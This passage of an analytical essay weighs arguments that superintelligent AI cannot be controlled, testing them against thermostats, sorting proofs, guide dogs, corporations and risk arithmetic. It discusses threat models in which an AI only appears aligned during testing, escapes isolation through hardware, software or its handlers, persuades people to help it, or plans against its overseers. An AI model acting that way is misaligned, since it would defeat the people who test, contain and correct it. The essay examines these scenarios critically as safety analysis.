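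The 9% figure depends heavily on the assumed productivity. If safety researchers were 100 times as productive, the same method would give 50%. A few companies build the most advanced systems, and one company's decision about safety can bind thousands of employees who have never been to a safety workshop, so the outcome isn't a lottery among individual researchers, as the method assumes. On the other hand, going to a workshop doesn't enable anyone to build a safe superintelligence, so 9% isn't an estimate of the chance of success.

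A more basic problem is that "arbitrary" changes meaning. In Rice's theorem, the tester has to work for every possible program. A careless company produces one particular program, using a method and data it knows. That program may be dangerous and extremely hard to check, but the theorem doesn't imply that nobody can check it. Even if the 91% were 100%, Rice's theorem would not show that the AI was uncontrollable.

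Yampolskiy's concern about careless builders doesn't depend on the theorem or the number. He also quotes an argument that somebody could take an AI with proven safety properties, remove those properties and distribute the result widely. So even if one group designs an AI that stays on the regulator's side, people may have to deal with other AIs that don't.

### What the designers actually choose

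A better reason to doubt Russell's reply is that people choose much less about a modern AI than the word "design" suggests. In one of his exercises, Ashby asks how much design goes into a penny stamp. If the stamp is specified as 15,000 dots, each with one of ten intensities, the answer is about 50,000 bits. If the Queen picks it from three drawings, the answer is 1.6 bits. Both are correct, because the artists who made the drawings had already done the rest of the selecting.

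AI developers are in a similar position to the Queen. They choose the training data, the training method and which version to release, but the training process sets the billions of numbers that determine what the model does. The Queen could rely on artists who understood what a stamp was for, whereas training reinforces whatever behaviour earns a high score. The developers may not notice where that behaviour differs from what they wanted.

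OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a surprise. During limited internal use, a model trained for long tasks failed in new ways that the company's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, added new tests and closer monitoring, and then restored limited access.

The argument against control now depends mainly on the premise that people can't reliably produce an AI whose aims stay close enough to their own, or distinguish it from one that only appears to share them. If this is true of superintelligence, the AI is again one of the disturbances, and the abilities that would have made it a good regulator make it a dangerous opponent. The law of requisite variety applies to the designers as well as to the AI, but it doesn't determine whether the designers will have the information they need, which depends on how well training and testing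 work.

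## Would the same arguments rule out controlling existing complex systems?

People already control many systems that they can't fully predict or explain and that have more possible states than anyone could count. If an argument that superintelligence can't be controlled implies that these systems can't be controlled either, it proves too much, meaning that the same reasoning leads to a conclusion known to be false. For example, someone who argues that nobody should eat mushrooms because some kinds are poisonous would have to say the same about berries.

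The test can't show that people will be able to control a superintelligence. It shows only that an argument has a false premise or leaves out something that sets AI apart. To find the fault, one can put another system in the AI's place and check the premises again. Three premises from the arguments so far are easy to test this way:

- Nobody can control a system that has more states than the controller.
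- Nobody can control what they can't predict.
- Nobody can control what they don't fully understand.

### Air, sorted lists and guide dogs

A cubic metre of air contains about 10²⁵ molecules. Even if each molecule had only two possible states, the air would have a variety of about 10²⁵ bits. A simple thermostat has a variety of 1 bit, because it can only turn a heater on or off. It still keeps the room within a degree or so of the chosen temperature, even though nobody can predict where a given molecule will be in a minute.

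The premise about states fails because, as with Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam's gas, the temperature depends only on the average energy of the molecules. There are so many molecules, moving more or less independently, that their random differences cancel out. This buffering typically keeps variation in the average to about one part in three trillion.

An AI's states may not cancel out in the same way. Nothing organises the molecules to produce a particular effect, whereas changing a single symbol in a program can change everything it does. So the thermostat example refutes the general premise, but anyone using it as a model for AI would have to show that most of the AI's states don't affect what people care about.

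A sorting program, which puts lists of numbers in order, is a better test because its states do matter. One simple method takes the numbers one at a time and inserts each in its proper place in a row that is already in order. A row of one number is in order, and each insertion keeps the row in order, so the whole list is in order at the end. No number goes missing, because the program only moves them. This short proof covers lists of every length.

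A list of 70 different numbers can be arranged in more than 10¹⁰⁰ orders, so nobody could test a sorting program on all of them. Nor could anyone say which number will end up in the middle of a long list without doing much of the sorting. People can still know that the program will do what they want. The example also shows that a program can be far faster than its users at a task without escaping their control.

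However, sorting is unusually easy to specify. "In order, with nothing missing" covers everything a user wants, and nobody has a comparably short and complete definition of safe behaviour. A trained neural network also isn't made of steps that somebody wrote with a proof in mind. Even for sorting, the proof assumes that the computer compares numbers correctly and has room for the whole list. Yampolskiy quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who warned readers about bugs in some of his code: "I have only proved it correct, not tried it."

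The premise about understanding fails most clearly for trained animals. A guide dog has roughly half a billion nerve cells in its cortex, and neither its trainer nor its blind owner can explain how these cells produce its behaviour. If the owner has 16 commands, each carries at most 4 bits. Trainers even teach guide dogs to disobey an order to step into traffic. The owner still gets safely to the shops, because training has shaped the dog's habits for that purpose.

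This control sometimes fails. In 2003 a tiger that had performed with the magician Roy Horn for years bit him in the neck during a show and nearly killed him. Dog trainers have advantages that people may lack with a superintelligence. They can observe many dogs, breed from the best and reject unsuitable ones, and a dog is unlikely to understand the selection process and behave well only until it passes.

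Firms and states are harder cases, because they can do things that no individual can. In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace takes a related argument, that goal-directed AI systems with bad goals will probably take the future out of human hands, and replaces "AI" with "corporation". She concludes that the argument proves too much, because corporations cause real problems but people don't generally see them as a threat to human survival. If corporations don't pose that threat because they consist of people, or because they aren't smart or coherent enough, then the original argument needs to include that reason. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* gives one such difference: firms outperform individuals only at tasks that divide well among many people. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* similarly calls them superintelligent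 "only in a limited sense". According to *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, states are a fairer test because they are the most powerful human organisations. Using states as the test weakens the objection, because an argument proves too much only if the extra conclusion is false, and nuclear-armed states might well destroy civilisation.

### Four hundred lamps

One argument from within cybernetics proves too much. Ranulph Glanville, a British cybernetician and design theorist, argued in *The Value of being Unmanageable* (2000) and elsewhere that strict control of even modest systems is beyond the computing power of the planet. *Transcomputability, (Glanville’s corollary of) Ashby’s law of requisite variety and epistemic processes* (Fischer, 2018) examines whether this claim is sound.

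Glanville starts from a physical limit proposed by Hans Bremermann, who estimated the most information that a gram of matter could process in a second. Multiplying this by the mass and age of the Earth gives a limit for the whole planet. Anything beyond that is "transcomputable". The figures, as Fischer reports them, are:

| Quantity | Size |
|---|---|
| Bits that one gram of matter can process in a second | 10⁴⁷ |
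| Bits that the Earth could have processed in its whole history | 10⁹³ |
| Ashby's limit for anything material | 10¹⁰⁰ |
| States of 30 pupils with 100 states each | 10⁶⁰ |
| States of 400 lamps, each on or off | 2⁴⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁰ |
| States of 30 pupils with a billion states each | 10²⁷⁰ |

Glanville's paper gives 10⁷³ for the Earth, which is probably a slip, since the multiplication comes to about 10⁹². The difference doesn't affect his argument. He infers that no teacher can have enough variety to control a class, and that the internet is beyond control. He also considers choosing the best five materials for a building transcomputable, because there are too many combinations of chemical elements to go through.

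Fischer objects that Glanville confuses controlling a system with running through all its states. A lecturer with eight light switches has 256 possible settings, but she may try only a dozen before finding one that suits her, and she controls the lights throughout. Expert players solve a Rubik's Cube in well under 100 moves, although going through all its positions at one turn a second would take about 100 times the age of the universe. Fischer's own computer screen had 5,184,000 pixels, each able to show about a billion colours. The number of possible pictures has nearly 47 million digits, but the computer sets every pixel 60 times a second.

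Glanville's mistake is to compare a number of states with a limit on the number of bits, which makes sense only for someone who examines the states one by one. Controlling 400 lamps takes 400 switches, which have the same 2⁴⁰⁰ combinations as the lamps, a variety of 400 bits. Setting the screen takes about 156 million bits per picture, or 9.3 billion bits a second, which is a lot for a person but ordinary for a computer.

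A billion states per pupil is only about 30 bits, far too few for a human brain. Even his larger class of 30 therefore has a variety of only about 900 bits, roughly as much as 112 characters of plain text. But a higher figure wouldn't help his argument, because a teacher who wants the class to be quiet doesn't need a separate response to each arrangement of the pupils' thoughts.

Glanville also uses a stricter version of the law, which requires the controller and the controlled system to have exactly the same variety. Fischer illustrates this with a household thermostat, whose switch and heater have two states each. The thermostat would not meet this requirement if one also counted the air molecules, as Glanville in effect does with the pupils' brains. Nor would a remote control with a spare button, though neither device would violate Ashby's theorem.

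The argument is partly right, because testing a system in every possible condition quickly becomes impossible as the number of variables grows. By Fischer's figures, a system with 308 on-off variables, or 194 variables with three values each, already needs about as many tests as the planet could have carried out. So nobody can test an AI on every input it might receive. Nobody can test the sorting program on every input either, but there is a proof that it always sorts correctly, and nobody has a comparable proof for an AI.

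Fischer calls Glanville's calculation "partially flawed" but keeps his advice that teachers and designers shouldn't seek strict control, because people learn from surprises. Glanville thought giving up control could make people more creative. The advice may suit a classroom, but it is much less attractive when a surprise could be fatal.

### Certain control and good enough control

If control requires certainty, nobody controls a thermostat, a sorting program or a guide dog. The thermostat's switch can stick, a stray particle can alter the computer's memory, and the dog can run after a cat. Yampolskiy's definition of full control requires this certainty. He quotes, as part of his evidence, the remark that "nothing human-made has ever been shown to be incapable of failing". He also proposes a "Fundamental Thesis of Security", according to which every security system eventually fails.

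If he is right, a superintelligence fails the standard for the same reason as a toaster. In The Great Simplification, Yampolskiy says some colleagues react this way. They tell him his conclusion is obviously true, since no software is safe, and ask why he bothers to argue for it.

People normally accept a lower standard, under which control is good enough if failures are rare and mild enough for the system to be worth having. Thermostats, sorting programs and guide dogs meet this standard, but some uses of large animals, such as keeping tigers, don't. Whether a system meets it depends on how often and how badly that system fails, which can't be determined from a general theorem.

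Whether AI can be controlled depends heavily on the standard of control, as Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* shows. Haider defines complete control as the ability to predict an AI's actions fully and keep it safe in every possible scenario. He argues that this is impossible, using much of the same evidence as Yampolskiy, including the "disobey" paradox and the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues. But Haider concludes that people should stop pursuing complete control, accept a small error rate, and put their resources into detecting and limiting harmful behaviour, while Yampolskiy wants a permanent ban. The impossibility results can't settle this disagreement, because both sides accept them and differ over how much risk is tolerable.

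It is unclear which systems Yampolskiy would count as controllable. He calls his verifiable tic-tac-toe program "in every sense fully controllable", yet he also writes that "even for relatively simple systems perfect control could be unattainable". A computer that plays tic-tac-toe can break down like any other. If hardware faults count, the tic-tac-toe player isn't fully controllable. If they don't, the sorting program is fully controllable too, and so would be a very capable AI if somebody could prove its program safe. Controllability would then depend on whether people can verify a program, regardless of its intelligence or variety.

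In The Great Simplification, he distinguishes narrow tools from general intelligence by what people can test. They can check a program that books flights for predictable mistakes, such as a flight that leaves after the date the traveller has to arrive. They can't list the possible mistakes of a system that invents new physics. This is sensible, but testing for known mistakes doesn't produce certainty. The protein-folding model he favours would presumably be a large neural network whose code nobody could verify the way they can verify a tic-tac-toe program.

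So he seems to accept good enough control for narrow tools and to demand certainty only for superintelligence. He mentions an intermediate standard, that a machine be as safe as an average person doing a similar task, but he expects society to reject it for very capable systems. It is consistent to ask more of a more dangerous machine, but the case against superintelligence then depends on what makes it more dangerous than the systems people already control.

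### Systems that think back

The most obvious difference is that a superintelligence could outthink its controllers, while the air in a room can't adapt to get past a thermostat. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* attributes a similar distinction to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, who held that a demon that adapts to its opponent's moves is more dangerous than one that lashes out at random. A system can adapt like this without a mind. A game-playing program can learn to beat its designer if the legal moves are known, it has a way to score them, and it can adjust its play to score higher.

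Yampolskiy applies the distinction to people. In The Great Simplification, he says that nobody has ever made a safe human, despite morals, laws of conduct and lie detectors. An employee may still steal data, or a spouse may cheat. But people have roughly equal intelligence and power, so a group can usually control an individual. He expects this to fail with a machine that is "a million times smarter".

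This reply deals with the thermostat and the sorting program. It may not prove that control is impossible, because greater intelligence doesn't always bring control. Grace points out that elephants don't rule gnats. On the other side, a writer Yampolskiy quotes says that people control tigers because people are smarter, even though tigers are stronger. A chess program can beat everyone at chess and still have no way to stop its owner from closing it. The outcome depends on whether the more intelligent side can use its intelligence to affect the other side's means of control. A superintelligence connected to the world's computers might be able to do this, and it could also persuade people to help it.

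A more intelligent party does not always work against a less intelligent one. Parents care for their babies, to use Yampolskiy's comparison. But parental affection evolved over millions of years, while AI developers have had a few decades to produce something similar in AI, using a less reliable method.

The argument that superintelligent AI cannot be controlled may also assume its conclusion. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* compares some accounts of dangerous AI to horror films in which a creature anticipates everything its victims do and can escape from any container. Someone who accepts those assumptions has already accepted that nothing can stop the creature, so no theorem about variety is needed. To avoid this, a defender of the argument has to give reasons to think a real AI would have such abilities and say how far they would extend.

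### Mistakes that people can correct

People rarely get control right on the first attempt. Engineers investigate a crash and change the aircraft, and a trainer whose dog pulls on the lead can practise again the next day. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Yampolskiy says that if somebody hacks your account, you get a new password and credit card, but when the risk is to human existence, "you only get one chance".

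Good enough control of an existing system often depends on such corrections, so its success doesn't show that people could manage a system whose first serious failure left no chance to make them. This is probably the most important difference between AI and the guide dog, because a guide-dog school can still learn from a dog that fails its training.

But the reply also depends on the claim that a fatal failure would come before there were enough smaller ones to learn from. Yampolskiy allows that people may have several attempts at the easier control problems and only one at the hardest. People could learn a good deal from the failures of weaker systems if those resembled the failures of superintelligence, but if a superintelligence failed in a completely new way, earlier successes might make its developers overconfident.

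Testing doesn't fully solve this problem. In The Great Simplification, Yampolskiy says that developers used to test a system and then decide whether to release it, but a sufficiently capable AI could be dangerous during the test. Isolating it from the internet helps for a time. He and his colleagues proposed such measures years ago, but he thinks they reduce the risk without eliminating it, because the system will eventually escape through the hardware, the software or the people who interact with it.

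An argument that a barrier will eventually fail can't establish that people lack control at the start, when they may still be able to decide not to continue. A barrier that lasts for a week may give them enough time to test a system, find a fault and switch it off, but it won't be enough if they then run the system for a hundred years.

### A million small risks

The third difference is the size of the worst outcome. A thermostat that fails once in ten years leaves a room cold, but that failure rate is far too high for a system whose failure could kill everyone. Even a tiny risk can become large if it is taken many times.

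Suppose each decision by a superintelligence has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, and the decisions are independent. The chance that it makes a million decisions without causing a catastrophe is 0.999999 to the power of one million, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63%.

| Number of decisions | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% |
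| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

An AI that made ten decisions a second would reach a million in a little over a day. To keep the total risk at 1% over a million decisions, the risk per decision would have to be about one in 100 million. A safety record that would be excellent for a surgeon might therefore be inadequate for a superintelligence. This is the best reason for setting a much higher standard, and it explains why Yampolskiy finds partial safety unacceptable.

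However, the calculation assumes that each decision's risk is independent of the others. Suppose instead that the only danger is a single flaw in the AI's design, which has a one-in-a-million chance of being there. Without the flaw, every decision is safe, so the total risk is one in a million however many decisions the AI makes. Real risks probably lie between these cases, since one fault can affect many decisions but new circumstances may also reveal new faults.

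The annual risk of catastrophe also doesn't have to reach zero for the total risk to stay small. If the chance of catastrophe were 1% in the first year and halved every year after that, the total chance over all future years would be about 2%. Any constant annual risk above zero would eventually add up to near certainty. So permanent safety requires people to keep reducing the annual risk fast enough, which might be very hard if AI became more capable at the same time.

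The same calculation applies to other dangers. A constant 1% annual chance of nuclear war would also mean about a 63% chance over a century. Yampolskiy seems willing to extend the argument this way, though one might take the extension as a sign that the argument proves too much. He says people shouldn't create anything they don't control or anything that could wipe out large numbers of humans, and gives experiments that make viruses more dangerous as another example.

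He can't consistently demand certainty from control but not from the alternative. A permanent ban on superintelligence would also have to hold forever, and somebody might break it in secret. The ban may still be much less risky than building the machine, but judging that requires estimates of how likely control and the ban are to fail.

### Whether the replies need the law

Grace's demand that an argument should mention whatever sets its subject apart applies to the argument from variety too. With the three differences written in, it might run as follows:

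1. A superintelligence might work against its overseers.
2. It would be much better at planning than they are, so it would find an action that they couldn't counter.
3. The action could do harm that nobody could reverse, so the overseers would have no chance to learn from it.
4. Even if this were unlikely on any one occasion, the risk would add up over many occasions.
5. Therefore people shouldn't expect to control a superintelligence safely for long.

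This argument passes the test that the earlier premises failed. It applies only to systems that plan against their controllers and could then destroy humanity, so it doesn't imply that nobody can control a thermostat, a sorting program or a guide dog. But it also doesn't mention the number of states that anything has, so someone who rejected Ashby's law could still accept it.

Step 2 describes an opponent that finds a gap in its overseers' responses, but the law doesn't determine whether such a gap exists or whether the AI can find it. Steps 3 and 4 concern irreversible harm and rare disasters. The inequality has no term for irreversibility, and it gives rare disasters very little weight. These replies therefore replace the argument from variety with a different, more plausible argument that needs its own evidence.

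A fourth difference, speed, does fit the law. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, one speaker imagines being a very fast worker whose boss has said, "Go invent a new nuclear fusion reactor". The worker would have to wait hours or days to learn whether the reactor should produce 10 gigawatts or 100, and so would probably make many of the decisions alone.

An overseer who gives one yes-or-no answer a day supplies at most 1 bit of information a day. If the AI faces 1,000 independent choices in that time, and the right answer to each is equally likely to be yes or no, at least 999 of the 1,000 bits of uncertainty remain, unless the AI has another source of information about what people want or most of the choices don't matter. A thermostat avoids this problem because a room cools slowly compared with the time it takes to switch on a heater.

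The law supports a real worry about any fast system whose choices require information that only people, who are slower, have. A trading program that must ask its owner about each sale is one example. How strongly the worry applies to superintelligence also depends on whether people can make the AI wait for their answers. Waiting would let people keep up, but it would give up much of the speed that made the AI useful.
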